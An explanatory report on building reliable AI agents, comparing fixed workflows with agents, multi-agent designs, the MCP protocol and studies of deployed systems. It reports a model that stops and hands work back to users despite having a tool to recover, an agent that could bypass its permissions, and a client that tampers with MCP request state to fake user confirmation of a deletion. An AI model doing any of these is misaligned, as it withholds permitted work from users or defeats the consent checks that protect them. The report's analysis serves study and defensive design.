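Agents did better than a fixed script in a study of code repair. *Workflows vs Agents for Code Translation* (Gray, Yotam and Udrea, 2025) compares two systems for translating 42 signal-processing functions from MATLAB into a language for designing computer chips. The first translation often contained syntax errors. One system repaired them with a fixed script and a long expert-written prompt, while the other let the model choose between checking the syntax, looking up examples and rewriting the code. Letting the model choose raised the final success rate from 18.3% to 23.2% with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, from 33.5% to 42.1% with a 30-billion one, and from 53.5% to 55.8% with a 235-billion one.

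The agent could also look up examples, which the script couldn't, but this alone doesn't explain the gain. When Gray and colleagues added examples to every prompt in the fixed script, success with the 30-billion-parameter model fell to 19.5%. The examples seem to have helped only when the agent looked them up after getting stuck. With the largest model, however, the script with examples in every prompt scored 58.1%, slightly above the agent.

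*Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science* (2026) also supports using agents. With the same model, Qwen3-Coder, two coding agents reproduced results from research code more often than a workflow of prompts did. With Claude Code as the harness, the success rate ranged from 82.1% to 96.3% across three categories of test. An agent can run the code, read the error and try something else, and a designer can't easily write those steps in advance.

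Fixed procedures had by far their largest advantage in structural engineering. In *StructureClaw* (2026), a structured workflow raised average success across nine models from 22.0% to 82.9%, and every model improved. Results also became more consistent, with the share of scenarios solved on all three attempts rising from 14.0% to 67.3%. But the workflow also supplied engineering guidance and validation, and the experiment can't separate their effects from that of the fixed order of steps. The generic agent produced a model of the structure in 87.0% of runs, but one faithful to the requirements in only 25.0% of runs. It probably failed more from lacking criteria for a correct result than from lacking a fixed order of steps.

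### Letting a model write the workflow once

A model can write the workflow. In *Compiled AI*, Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 write short functions from a specification and place them inside tested templates. Each function had to pass checks for security, syntax, execution and accuracy before use. Ordinary code then handled every transaction. Unlike a program that an agent writes in the middle of a job, this code is tested before it serves the first real customer, and the same code serves all the later ones.

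On 400 function-calling requests from the Berkeley leaderboard, the method completed 96%. The other 16 failed the accuracy check before deployment. Trooskens and colleagues give no accuracy for calling the model directly on the same requests, so the experiment doesn't show which method was more accurate. Writing a workflow took 9,600 tokens, while calling the model directly took 552 tokens per transaction, so the workflow used fewer tokens overall after about 17 transactions. At a million transactions a month, the estimated cost was $555 for the workflow and $22,000 for direct calls. These savings assume that the same workflow runs repeatedly. The code gave identical outputs every time, compared with 95% of the time for the model.

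On 5,680 invoices with varied layouts and scanning errors, code using fixed text patterns alone extracted 20.3% of key fields correctly and did worst on customer names and amounts of money. A hybrid, in which fixed code called the model to read each field, reached 80.0%, the same as using the model directly. The hybrid was more accurate than the model on individual invoice lines (80.4% against 74.5%). Its median time was also shorter, at 2.7 seconds against 6.3, but retries raised the hybrid's mean above 10 seconds.

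The kettle shop's workflow already divides the work this way, with the model reading the message and code applying the refund rules. If the model extracts a plausible but wrong order number, the code will still use it. A mistake in the specification is worse, because the code will repeat it for every customer. Trooskens and colleagues, most of whom work for a company that automates such workflows, recommend ordinary agents for open-ended tasks where the system must work out the steps as it goes. They did not test their method on τ-bench or similar conversations.

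A model can also revise a workflow while it runs. In *ControlScope* (2026), programs that ran unchanged solved 13 of 20 tasks. When a reviewing model with its reasoning mode on could change the remaining steps, they solved 15 or 16. A faster reviewer without reasoning did not improve the results, and in one test the programs solved only 10. With only 20 tasks these differences are imprecise, but they suggest that a weak reviewer can spoil a working plan.

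### What a compulsory check contributes

*LLM-Driven Design of Physics-Constrained Constitutive Models* (Tacke, Busch and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of a check that the agent couldn't skip. One model call, the Creator, wrote programs that predict how brain tissue, rubber or pig skin deforms under load. Such programs must obey nine physical constraints, such as not creating energy out of nothing. A second call to the same model, the Inspector, read every program and sent back any in which it found a violation. Separate numerical tests then determined which of the approved programs broke a constraint.

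With the Inspector, the share of physically invalid programs fell from 10% to 5% for Claude Opus 4.7 and from 53% to 40% for Kimi K2.5, an open model. Each setup produced about 120 approved programs, so the improvement for Opus is roughly six programs and could be due to chance.

This Inspector was much weaker than the check in the earlier calculation, which caught 90% of errors. It cut the share of invalid programs by half for Opus and by a quarter for Kimi. It also rejected valid programs, which made up 97% of a sample of the Opus Inspector's rejections. These false alarms wasted work but seldom blocked it, because the Opus Creator usually passed inspection on its next attempt.

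In another version, the Inspector could run the numerical tests itself but was told to run them only when unsure. Kimi's share of valid programs rose from 60% to 83%. Opus's share fell slightly, from 95% without the tests to 93%. Opus was sometimes confident that the program met a constraint it actually broke, so it didn't run the test that would have exposed the error.

Tacke and colleagues made the tests optional to measure the models' judgement. In a working system, code could run every test on every program, and by the study's own measure no invalid program would get through. The numerical tests sample many deformations and can't prove that a program is valid, but they don't depend on a model's ability to detect its own errors. The record checks inside the shop's `issue_refund` also run on every refund, not only those the agent considers doubtful.

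### One agent or several?

The Creator and Inspector form a small multi-agent system, in which several model loops exchange work or messages. Larger systems can divide a job or debate an answer. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared one agent with four multi-agent designs on six benchmarks, keeping the tools, prompts and computing budget the same. The best result was 80.8% above the single agent's score, on financial analysis that splits into separate parts. The worst was 70.0% below it, on planning tasks where each step depends on the one before. (These are relative changes, so a rise from 30% to 54% would count as 80%.)

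Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent exceeded about 45% accuracy. By their measure, independent agents amplified errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold when a coordinating agent checked the work. Their predictive model explained only about 37% of the variation in performance, although it identified the best design for 87% of the configurations held back for testing.

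A fair comparison has to count how often each system calls the model. Five agents that debate for two rounds make about ten calls, so they may win because they get more attempts. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) audited nine studies for this effect. In one of them, a single attempt averaged 67.0%, a debate among five agents averaged 71.5%, and a majority vote over the five agents' answers before the debate scored 74.7%. Across the audit, several agents beat a single attempt in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those the advantage disappeared once the single model could also sample repeatedly.

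Sajjadi Mohammadabadi offers a simple model of why discussion can hurt. Let $p$ be the share of agents with the right answer, $a$ the chance that a round of discussion corrects a wrong answer, and $b$ the chance that it spoils a right one. Accuracy then changes by

$$(1-p)\,a - p\,b,$$

which is negative whenever $p > a/(a+b)$. If discussion corrects 30% of wrong answers and spoils 10% of right ones, it helps agents that start below 75% accuracy and harms those that start above it. Real discussions don't have such constant rates, but the formula explains why a reviewer that helped an older model can hurt a better one.

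Evidence from reasoning tests is mixed, and the effects are small. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) found that single agents matched or beat groups of agents with the same budget of reasoning tokens. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) found that groups beat repeated sampling by 1.3 and 2.7 percentage points on a set of exam questions, using similar compute.

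Long documents can produce much larger differences in either direction. In *It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows* (2026), a single agent scored 48.0% on questions about long documents, while a multi-agent workflow using the same model scored 40.5%. On a harder version of the test, the workflow scored 51.6% and the single agent 12.3%. The researchers consider a workflow worthwhile only where a single agent fails, so their harder tasks may favour workflows by design.

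Using several agents is most promising when the work divides into independent parts or when each agent has information that the others lack. If they all read the same message, such as one about a single cracked kettle, discussing it adds computation but no new information.

### Do fixed workflows hold newer models back?

Designers often add steps to make up for something a model does badly. Critics of workflows argue that these steps then limit newer models that don't have the same weakness. For example, a team might have split refunds into five small calls because its 2024 model lost track of long instructions. If the team keeps the five calls, a newer model will receive only part of the case in each call, even though it could handle the whole case at once.

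Some evidence supports them. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the fixed workflow's lead disappeared with stronger models. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), strong models built harnesses for weaker ones. The harnesses helped less when the model running inside them was more capable, and could disrupt things that model already did correctly. *ReCreate* (2026) compared five coding agents that all used GPT-4o. The best solved 147 of 300 problems, but together they solved 184, so each design failed on some problems that the same model solved with another design. Part of that difference is luck, since running one agent five times would also solve more problems than running it once. In its 2026 guide, Anthropic now advises developers to try a planned pipeline first as a single agent, with the steps written in the prompt, and to split it only if that agent isn't reliable enough.

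None of this shows that fixed steps make a strong model much worse. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the fixed workflow performed better with better models, and Sonnet 4.6 did as well inside it as when choosing its own steps. Sonnet gained about 11 points only when it could also write its own simulation code, which changed the tool interface as well as the control flow. A team whose workflow seems to limit a new model should therefore check whether the cause is the order of steps or the tools.

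Defenders of workflows reply that a fixed procedure also lowers cost and makes a system more predictable and easier to audit. The evidence on cost is strong. The fixed workflow produced the most successes per million tokens with all five of Zhang and colleagues' models, and compiled workflows saved even more. The evidence for predictability is the higher rate of success on all three attempts in *StructureClaw* and the identical outputs of compiled code. The case for audit rests mainly on reasoning. Trooskens and colleagues note that an auditor can trace each decision to a particular line of fixed code, but they didn't test whether auditors find mistakes faster that way. Companies still value these benefits. In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 16 of 20 deployed systems used structured workflows, and the teams chose them largely for control.

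Even a predictable workflow has some unpredictable cases. Pal and Bhattacharya analysed 251,734 purchases at a multinational company. The average case took about six steps, but one in a hundred took 24 or more, and the longest took 990. When they included the value and the type of item in the description of each situation, about one decision in eight involved a combination of situation and action that appeared fewer than 1,000 times in the log. Writing a branch for each of these combinations would be slow, and an agent or a member of staff may handle them better.

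The kettle shop should keep the date check and the customer's confirmation in code, because they protect the shop whichever model it uses. A separate call that extracts the order number may be there only because an older model needed it. When the shop changes models, it can replay past cases several times with and without that call, and remove the call if the results are no worse.

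## What do standard protocols such as MCP add?

The kettle shop's programmers wrote their four refund tools for one agent. Suppose the staff now want to use those tools from a chat application and a coding assistant, and the shop wants all its AI applications to reach its courier and accounting package. Without a shared standard, every application needs its own connector to every service, so m applications and n services need up to m × n connectors. If each application and service implements a shared standard once, only m + n implementations are needed. Five applications and forty services would need 45 implementations instead of up to 200 connectors.

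MCP is the most widely used standard of this kind. It specifies how an application discovers and calls tools, but not how the model chooses among them. Experiments by Shi, Pang and Li suggest that the shared format doesn't by itself make agents succeed more often. MCP matters more for reliability when a call fails or a service changes.

### Hosts, clients and servers

The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) defines three roles: host, server and client. The host is the AI application, which includes the harness. A server is a program that offers tools, either on the user's machine or over the internet. The host creates a client for each server it uses, and each client communicates only with its own server. The host keeps the full conversation, and servers should receive only the information they need. The courier's server therefore doesn't receive a customer's complaint unless the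 model includes it in a tool call's arguments.

Suppose the shop offers its four tools through an MCP server. The client sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns its definitions. Here is a shortened reply with one tool:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1,
 "result": {
   "resultType": "complete",
   "tools": [{
     "name": "issue_refund",
     "description": "Refund all or part of one order. Look up the order first.",
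     "inputSchema": {"type": "object",
                     "required": ["order_id", "amount", "reason"]}
   }],
   "ttlMs": 300000, "cacheScope": "private"}}
```

The last line allows the client to reuse the list for five minutes. The harness puts the definitions into the model's context, and when the model writes a structured tool call, the client sends it on as a `tools/call` request:

```json
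{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "issue_refund",
   "arguments": {"order_id": "K-4821", "amount": 40, "reason": "damaged"}}}
```

A real request also carries the protocol version and a list of the features the client supports. The server runs the function and returns the result, which the harness adds to the context.

The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error. A protocol error is a problem with the request itself, such as a call to a tool that doesn't exist, and the model is less likely to be able to fix it. A tool execution error, such as "The 30-day refund period has ended", arrives as an ordinary result marked `isError: true`. Clients should show tool execution errors to the model so that it can correct itself.

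If the model writes a program that calls the tools but doesn't check the `isError` field, the program will treat a failed refund as a success and move on to the next one. The Model Context Protocol's *Client best practices* therefore advises hosts to turn results marked as errors into exceptions, which stop a program unless it handles them.

### Adoption and governance

In its July 2026 release announcement, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported almost half a billion downloads a month across its main software development kits (SDKs), and over a billion total downloads each for the Python and TypeScript SDKs. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports over 400 million downloads a month, four times as many as at the start of the year, and more than 950 servers in Claude's directory. These numbers show rapid growth, but they don't measure how many people or agents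 use MCP, because automated systems download the same package repeatedly.

Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 and donated it in December 2025 to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. According to the Model Context Protocol's *SEP guidelines*, changes begin as written proposals, which remain drafts until a working group or the project's core maintainers agree to sponsor them. Two newer rules should make the standard more stable. The project must wait at least twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it. The Model Context Protocol's *2026-07-28 release candidate* (2026) adds that a change can't become final until the project's shared test suite covers it.

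MCP connects an agent to tools, while the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects agents to each other. Google introduced A2A in April 2025 and later gave it to the Linux Foundation. An agent publishes a card that describes its skills. Other agents can then send that agent tasks and follow their progress without seeing its prompts or tools. The shop's agent could use A2A to ask a courier's agent to trace a parcel, but it would still have to decide whether to rely on the answer.

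### What changed in July 2026

The revision of 28 July 2026 is the largest since MCP's launch. Its main change is the removal of sessions. Previously, a client opened a session with one running copy of a server and had to include the session's identifier in every later request. A company that ran several copies had to route each client's requests to the same copy or keep sessions in a shared store. Each request now contains everything the server needs to interpret it, so any copy can answer, and a restart is less likely to interrupt an agent's work.

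Some jobs still need data kept between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket. The server now returns a handle, for example `bsk_a1b2c3`, and the model passes it back as an ordinary argument. The project's maintainers report that this works better than hidden session data, because the model can see the handle and use it across tools, but they give no measurements. However, a model can now confuse two handles, or lose one when the harness shortens a long history. Under Model Context Protocol guidance, servers should state how long a handle lasts and return a clear error once it has expired. Servers should also check on every call that the caller is allowed to use that handle.

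The revision made dropped connections riskier for tools that change something. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), clients can no longer resume a broken response stream and must resend the request with a new ID. Under the protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), the server treats the closed stream as a cancellation and stops work as soon as practical. But the shop's server may have paid the refund just before the connection broke. The resent request looks new, so a simple server would pay again. Munjal demonstrates this case in conference slides on refunds, where the only fault is a lost response.

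The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026) warns that MCP doesn't directly enforce idempotency, the property that repeating an operation has no further effect, and that developers may implement it badly or overlook it. The document covers the previous revision of MCP, but the July changes don't guarantee safe repetition either. The shop has to build that guarantee into `issue_refund`, and a later section explains how.

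A tool can also pause to ask the user a question. Earlier revisions allowed this too, but the server usually had to keep a connection open while it waited. The Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) describes the new procedure, which for a refund would run as follows:

1. The client calls `issue_refund`.
2. The server replies that it needs input and includes a question, such as "Refund $40 for order K-4821?". It can add a coded string that records how far it has got.
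3. The host puts the question to the customer.
4. The client sends the original call again with the answer and the string.

This gives the shop a standard way to record consent outside the model, much like the confirmation button described earlier. However, the coded string passes through the client, where somebody could change it. *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Körbächer, 2026) describes a server that asks for confirmation before deleting three files. A dishonest client returns a string that names a different file and skips to the step after the confirmation, so the server treats the deletion as confirmed by the user. MCP requires servers to protect the string against tampering whenever it affects permissions or the work itself. Even a genuine string can arrive twice, so the server must also avoid paying a one-time refund twice.

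Körbächer points out two more problems. MCP doesn't prevent a server from requesting more input indefinitely, so developers should limit the number of rounds. The server's code also restarts from the beginning on each retry, so if it takes an action before requesting input, it may repeat that action when the answer arrives.

The other changes have smaller effects on reliability:

- **Schemas.** Tools can use all of JSON Schema 2020-12, including the conditional rules described earlier.
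- **Long jobs.** An optional extension called Tasks lets a server answer with a task handle. The client uses it to check progress and collect the result later, so a job such as forty refunds doesn't depend on one open connection.
- **Authorisation.** Before completing a login, a client must check the identity of the login service if the response includes it. It also can't reuse credentials with a different login service.
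- **Headers.** Each request over the internet names its tool in an HTTP header. A company's gateway can therefore block or limit calls to `issue_refund` without reading the rest of the message.
- **Order.** Servers should list their tools in the same order each time. The stated reason is caching, but a fixed order may also make agents more consistent, since models often choose the first of several equivalent tools.

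Optional features reduce the m + n benefit. For example, if the shop's refund tool needs to ask for confirmation, it can't complete a refund through an application that doesn't support such questions. Körbächer advises servers to refuse clearly in that case instead of carrying on without the answer.

### What the standard leaves to servers

A standard can secure the form of a message, but not the quality of the tool that receives it.

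| Matter | What MCP standardises | What the server's developers must get right |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The request for a list of tools | Accurate names and descriptions |
| Calls | The form of requests, results and errors | Correct behaviour |
| Permission | The login procedure | Which orders each user may refund |
| Retries | A new ID for each attempt | Paying only once |
| Changes | An optional notice that the list has changed | Keeping each tool's meaning stable |

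Even the standardised parts depend on correct implementation. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) catalogues reported faults, including 19 in which a server's tools were missing or unusable. In 16, the server had declared or registered a tool wrongly, for example with a faulty schema. In the other three, the server had registered the tool properly but clients couldn't find it. An agent affected by such a fault lacks a function that its developers think it has.

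Login procedures help only if developers use them. The NSA notes that authorisation is optional in MCP and that many implementations omit authentication entirely. It also criticises how some systems handle consent, because a server a user has already approved can often gain new abilities or access to more data without new approval.

Servers also change over time for ordinary reasons. MCP lets a server notify clients when its tool list changes, but the Agentic AI Foundation warns that some clients don't handle these notices correctly. The notices also don't help if a tool's behaviour changes while the list stays the same. Suppose the shop's payment company switches its refund tool from dollars to cents and forgets to update the description. A call for 40 still fits the schema, the server reports success, and the customer receives 40 cents. An agent that passed every test last month would fail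 on every refund, although neither the model nor the harness had changed.

The shop can reduce this risk by saving a copy of each outside server's tool list and comparing the current list with it before the agent uses the tools. But only regular test calls with known answers would catch the switch to cents. MCP also lets servers attach annotations describing how a tool behaves, but clients must treat these as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

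### Error messages for the wrong reader

Many MCP servers are thin wrappers around web services built for human programmers, and their error messages are often written for programmers too. In *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, Xu and Wu (2026) collected 3,001 error messages from 150 popular servers. Nearly all the messages gave the cause of the failure, and 949 also included instructions on what to do next. About half of these instructions depended on something the server couldn't know, such as whether the reader could use a terminal. Of the 67 instructions for problems with credentials, 62 involved a terminal command, a configuration change or a visit to a web page. An agent that can only call the server's tools can't do any of these.

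Xu and Wu tested how agents react to different error messages. They made one tool call fail in multi-turn tasks from the Berkeley leaderboard, then continued from the same point with each message. The 168 scenarios covered seven types of failure, and each of five OpenAI models tried every message three times. An agent counted as recovered if all the simulated services ended the turn in the correct state. The table gives average recovery rates, in per cent, for the three types of failure where the message mattered.

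| Failure | "Operation failed." | Cause only | Cause and advice that names no server tool | Cause and the name of the right tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expired login | 61 | 82 | 45 | 84 |
| Rate limit | 59 | 5 | 6 | 88 |
| Missing permission | 0 | 0 | 28 | 53 |

For the expired login, the unhelpful advice was to run a terminal command. The agents had a login tool and had used it earlier in the conversation, but many stopped when they read the command. GPT-6 Astra recovered in 75% of trials when it saw only the cause and in 6% when the message included the command. In most of its failures, it left the problem to the user, for example by asking them to sign in again. GPT-5.5's recovery rate fell less, from 76% to 58%.

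When agents hit the rate limit, which restricts how often a client can call a service, the message "Wait before retrying." led to almost no recoveries. A message that named the call to repeat raised the recovery rate to 88%. Agents that saw only "Operation failed." recovered far more often than agents that were told the cause, presumably because many of them tried again.

The wording of the error message made almost no difference when the mistake was in the agent's own call, such as a missing field or a wrong unit. Agents could see what they had sent, and recovery stayed within four points whatever the message. This fits the earlier result that a policy guard works better when it explains its refusals, because an agent can't tell from its own call what the rule is.

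Xu and Wu suggest that newer models follow written instructions more literally, so they give up when they can't carry one out. OpenAI's advice to developers supports this, since it describes GPT-6 Astra as more likely to stop and hand work back. But the evidence that the most capable agents are affected most comes from 24 login scenarios and five models from one company, and Astra's large drop accounts for much of the pattern. The terminal command belonged to a Reddit tool, while the failed call in the published example was to a ticket system, so a careful model might stop because the message looks wrong.

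The recovery rates also give credit for persistence that a real service might not want. The simulated rate limit allowed an immediate retry, but a real one could reject the retry too. For a missing permission, the accepted repair was to log in again with the same credentials, although some companies would prefer an agent to report the refusal to a person. Astra's tendency to stop lowers its success rate but probably does less damage than repeated attempts to get past a block.

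The survey suggests that the login experiment represents a minority of real cases. Of the 62 credential messages containing a request for something outside MCP, only 12 came from the five servers with a tool that could have fixed the problem. In the other 50 cases, the agent couldn't have fixed the problem itself, so asking the user was reasonable.

Server developers can fix this with little work by adding the next step to their error messages. For a rate limit, the developers of every server can include the call to repeat, because that call is always to one of the server's own tools. The shop's message "This customer has no such order." could continue with "Call `find_orders` with the customer's email address."

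Developers who use other people's servers can't rewrite the messages, but they can filter them. Xu and Wu used a small model, GPT-6 Luna, to delete every instruction from a message before the agent read it, which raised recovery from the expired login from 45% to 82%. Filtering all 949 survey messages that contained instructions cost nine cents. The filter should apply only to login errors, because it would do harm on rate limits and missing permissions, where agents rarely recovered without an instruction.

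### The cost of a large catalogue

Connecting an MCP server is easy, so hosts tend to accumulate tools, and each tool's definition takes up space in the model's context. mcp.directory's *MCP context bloat* cites a measurement from November 2025 in which seven servers used 67,300 tokens, about a third of the model's context, before the user had typed anything. GitHub's server alone needed about 18,000 tokens for 27 tools.

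A host can avoid most of this overhead by loading tool definitions only when the agent needs them. It still fetches every server's list, but at first it shows the model only a search tool. To issue a refund, the model would search for "refund", receive a few tool names with short descriptions, request the full schema of the one it wants, and then make the call. The search can match keywords, compare meanings, or use a second model. Using a second model costs more but usually works well, according to the Model Context Protocol guide.

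Anthropic reports that its search tool cuts token use by 85%, and the MCP guide illustrates the method with an example in which token use falls from about 150,000 to 2,000. Both figures come from the methods' developers and measure tokens, not completed tasks. Success may improve much less, since a long list of unrelated tools barely affected the accuracy of ordinary tool calls in tests by Patel and colleagues.

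Loading tools on demand also has drawbacks. Each search takes an extra step. Model providers usually charge less for the beginning of a prompt if it hasn't changed since the last request, and adding a tool in the middle of a conversation can lose that discount, which can cost more than the shorter list saves. A harness can avoid this by sending every call through a single general tool that takes a name and a set of arguments. Constrained decoding then can't enforce each tool's own schema, so the harness or the server has to check the arguments afterwards.

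The July revision also leaves the searching to the host, which now has to decide which tool definitions the model sees. The Agentic AI Foundation describes how Prime Video, Amazon's streaming service, used MCP's session identifier to reveal tools gradually. The revision removed that identifier, and a server's tool list can no longer change because of a client's earlier requests.

The MCP guide recommends switching to on-demand loading once tool definitions take up between 1% and 5% of the context. If the kettle shop's four tools were as long as GitHub's, they would need fewer than 3,000 tokens, just over 1% of a 200,000-token context, so the shop can load them all at the start. An office assistant connected to dozens of services has too many definitions to do this and needs to load them on demand.

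### Results with real servers

An agent that searches for its tools can fail to find them. *LiveMCPBench* (2025) manually classified the failures of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 when they searched a large collection of MCP tools. Some agents searched for a single tool that would both find news and make a PDF, although the collection had a separate tool for each step. Agents often didn't change the query after a poor result. In other cases the search system missed a suitable tool, or the agent found the right one and called it with wrong arguments.

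Stronger models seem to be better at searching for tools. In *TheMCPCompany*, whose servers offered more than 18,000 tools, GPT-5 did almost as well when it had to find the right tools itself as when the researchers supplied them. Smaller models benefited less from the catalogue of tools, and even the best models struggled in complex business systems.

Other failures have little to do with the model. *MCPToolBench++* (2025) lists typical error messages from real MCP calls, and several came from the server's environment. A browser tool failed because the browser wasn't installed, and search tools failed because an outside service rejected the request or returned nothing. Both benchmarks date from August 2025, and current models probably make fewer mistakes of their own, but a better model still can't open a browser that isn't installed.

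Enterprise tests by Bechard and colleagues suggest that the server's design matters a lot. ServiceNow's and ERPNext's servers both used MCP, but GPT-5.4 completed far more of the tasks with ERPNext's few general tools than with ServiceNow's many narrow ones. ServiceNow's tasks don't seem to have been harder, because the same model did somewhat better on them than on ERPNext's when it used a shell.

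## How are the agents that organisations rely on built?

Most deployed agents that researchers have studied follow steps a team laid out in advance, and hand over to a person after only a few steps. The fullest evidence comes from Melissa Pan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, and four other organisations, whose study *Measuring Agents in Production* covers agents in use during 2025. Some agents have far more freedom, particularly in software and AI research, where an expert can check the result and try again.

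### Deployed agents in 2025

Pan and colleagues interviewed the engineers behind 20 systems between April and November 2025. Fourteen systems were in full production and six in final pilots, all with real users. They also received 306 valid responses to a survey of people who build agents, 86 of them about systems in production or pilot use. Every survey question was optional, so some percentages are based on far fewer than 86 answers.

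| Finding | Share | Based on |
|---|---|---|
| The system follows a structured workflow | 16 of 20 | Interviews |
| The agent explores without constraints | 1 of 20 | Interviews |
| The team has no benchmark set for testing | 15 of 20 | Interviews |
| The agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 survey answers |
| The agent takes fewer than five steps before a person intervenes | 47% | 60 survey answers |
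| The main users are the organisation's own employees | 52% | 67 survey answers |
| Users can wait minutes or longer for a response | 66% | 53 survey answers |
| People check the agent's outputs | 74% | 31 survey answers |
| Technical performance, including reliability, is the biggest challenge | 38% | 29 survey answers |
| The system uses more than one model | 59% | 22 survey answers |

One of the 20 systems helps clinicians get approval from insurers. It always looks up the patient's coverage, then checks whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The model decides how to carry out each step but not which step comes next. Teams often built such workflows by adapting a business process they already had, so the fixed order may come from the old process as much as from doubts about the model.

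Only one agent explored freely. It moves code to newer versions of Spark, a data-processing system. It works in a sandbox, and its changes reach the real code only after automated checks. The other three systems are presumably in between.

The interviewed teams attributed step limits to the difficulty of the problem, plans that varied from run to run, and the time each step takes. Most systems did not need to respond quickly, however. Fifteen of the 20 could work in the background, and teams reported that an agent taking several minutes was still about ten times faster than a person doing the same job. This leaves time for extra checks that a live conversation might not allow.

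### How teams made unreliable agents usable

Even if reliability was the biggest problem, teams still had to get agents to real users. Pan and colleagues found that they did so mainly by restricting what the agent could do and where it could do it.

Six of the 20 teams gave their agents read-only access. One such agent investigates outages, writes a bug report and proposes a plan, which engineers then carry out. Three teams used sandboxes. One built a wrapper interface, a set of functions that hides the inner workings of its production tools, and let the agent call only those functions. The kettle shop's `issue_refund` is a small wrapper of this kind, because the agent never touches the payment system directly. Another team gave its agent the same permissions as the person using it, but found these hard to enforce because the agent could bypass them when tools or documents had conflicting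 permissions.

Teams also released agents to their own employees first. A wrong answer usually does less harm inside a company than in front of a customer, and someone who knows the subject is often nearby to correct it.

Most of these measures limit damage without making the agent succeed more often. With read-only access, for example, a wrong diagnosis can't change a live system unless an engineer acts on it, but the diagnosis is no more likely to be right. If the agent blames the wrong server, the engineer still loses time and may even believe the diagnosis. A team can therefore run a fairly unreliable agent without serious incidents, which makes a lack of incidents weak evidence of the agent's accuracy.

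Human checks can improve what reaches the user. The 74% figure covers checks during development as well as in live use, so it doesn't mean that a person approved every action in three quarters of the systems. Some teams had a second model score its confidence in each answer. Experts then reviewed the low-scoring answers and a random sample of the high-scoring ones, which could reveal mistakes that the second model had missed.

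The interviews also showed where these measures fell short. In seven cases, the team's tests didn't cover enough of the work, so experts had to review outputs while the team built its own test set. In five, the agent made more mistakes as tasks grew more complex, especially when it had to combine different kinds of data. In five, some of them already counted above, the security and compliance requirements of older systems limited what the agent could do.

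### When a better model breaks a working agent

A new model can break an agent that worked well with the old one. Pan and colleagues report that harnesses, prompts and tests become fitted to one model's behaviour, and that some teams keep old models running alongside new ones for this reason. The one case they identify is a system that assists with software development from start to finish. The survey doesn't show how common the problem is, because many respondents used several models but teams also do this to save money on easy steps or to handle speech.

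Even a small change in a model's replies can cause trouble. Suppose the kettle shop's old model always gave just the number when asked for an order number, and the shop's code passes that reply straight to `get_order`. The new model replies "The order number is K-4821." The answer is correct, but every lookup fails. A schema for the reply would prevent this failure. Changes in judgement are harder to guard against, such as GPT-6 Astra giving up more readily in Xu and Wu's login tests.

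Upgrades also discourage teams from fine-tuning, which means training a model further on their own examples. Fourteen of the 20 teams used models without fine-tuning them. Teams considered it a lot of work, and they would have to repeat it with each new version of the model.

The 15 teams without a benchmark set relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, in which some users get the new version while others keep the old one. These teams may not discover that an upgrade has broken something until real users have tried it. Keeping the old model can therefore seem safer, but they can do so only while the provider still offers it, and they miss any improvements in the new one.

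### Did these choices cause the success?

*Measuring Agents in Production* describes what teams with working agents chose. It can't show that those choices made the agents work, because it has no comparable group of failed projects. If 80% of abandoned projects also used structured workflows, workflows made no difference to which projects survived. The researchers also relied on teams' accounts and did not audit the systems, so the study can't show whether the 16 structured workflows failed less often than the other four systems.

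When Pan and colleagues included prototypes and research systems in their survey results, which raised the number of answers about steps from 60 to 89, agents tended to run longer before a person intervened. The researchers conclude that teams deliberately tighten limits as they approach production. This is plausible and fits what the interviewed teams said, but the survey looked at different systems at one time and didn't follow any from prototype to launch. The difference could also arise because highly autonomous prototypes fail to reach production, or because researchers build them for other kinds of work.

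The sample is also far from random. Pan and colleagues found participants largely through their professional networks and events about agents, and the interviewed teams were mostly in the Americas. Even with a random sample of 60, the 68% figure would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. The study's two samples also differ on whether teams use ready-made frameworks. Seventeen of the 20 interviewed teams had written their own harness, while 61% of 29 survey respondents used a framework such as LangChain. The results clearly depend on who answers, and Pan and colleagues themselves advise against treating their figures as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

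The models available in late 2026 are also much stronger than those the teams in the study used, such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3. If stronger models gain less from fixed workflows, as Zhang and colleagues' tests suggest, some teams that chose workflows in 2025 might choose differently now. Other reasons for restricting an agent, such as legal requirements or the consequences of a wrong insurance decision, apply to newer models as well.

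### Six thousand public workflows

A much larger study, *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026), found far less human control. It analysed 6,003 public templates that include a language model. The templates are workflows that users of n8n have shared for others to copy. n8n is an open-source program in which people automate work by connecting apps and services, shown on screen as boxes called nodes.

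The model usually sits inside a larger program. In the most common arrangement, found in 27% of the places where a model appears, ordinary logic comes immediately before and after it. Only 23% of the templates are simple chains of steps. The rest have more complex structures, such as branches or loops.

In 4,268 of the 6,003 templates, the researchers could trace a path from the model's output to an outside action, such as sending an email or updating a database. The path included some kind of check or branching logic in 2,509 of them and no such step in 1,592. Only 167 had a human approval step, which is 3.9% of the templates that could act on the outside world and 2.8% of all templates.

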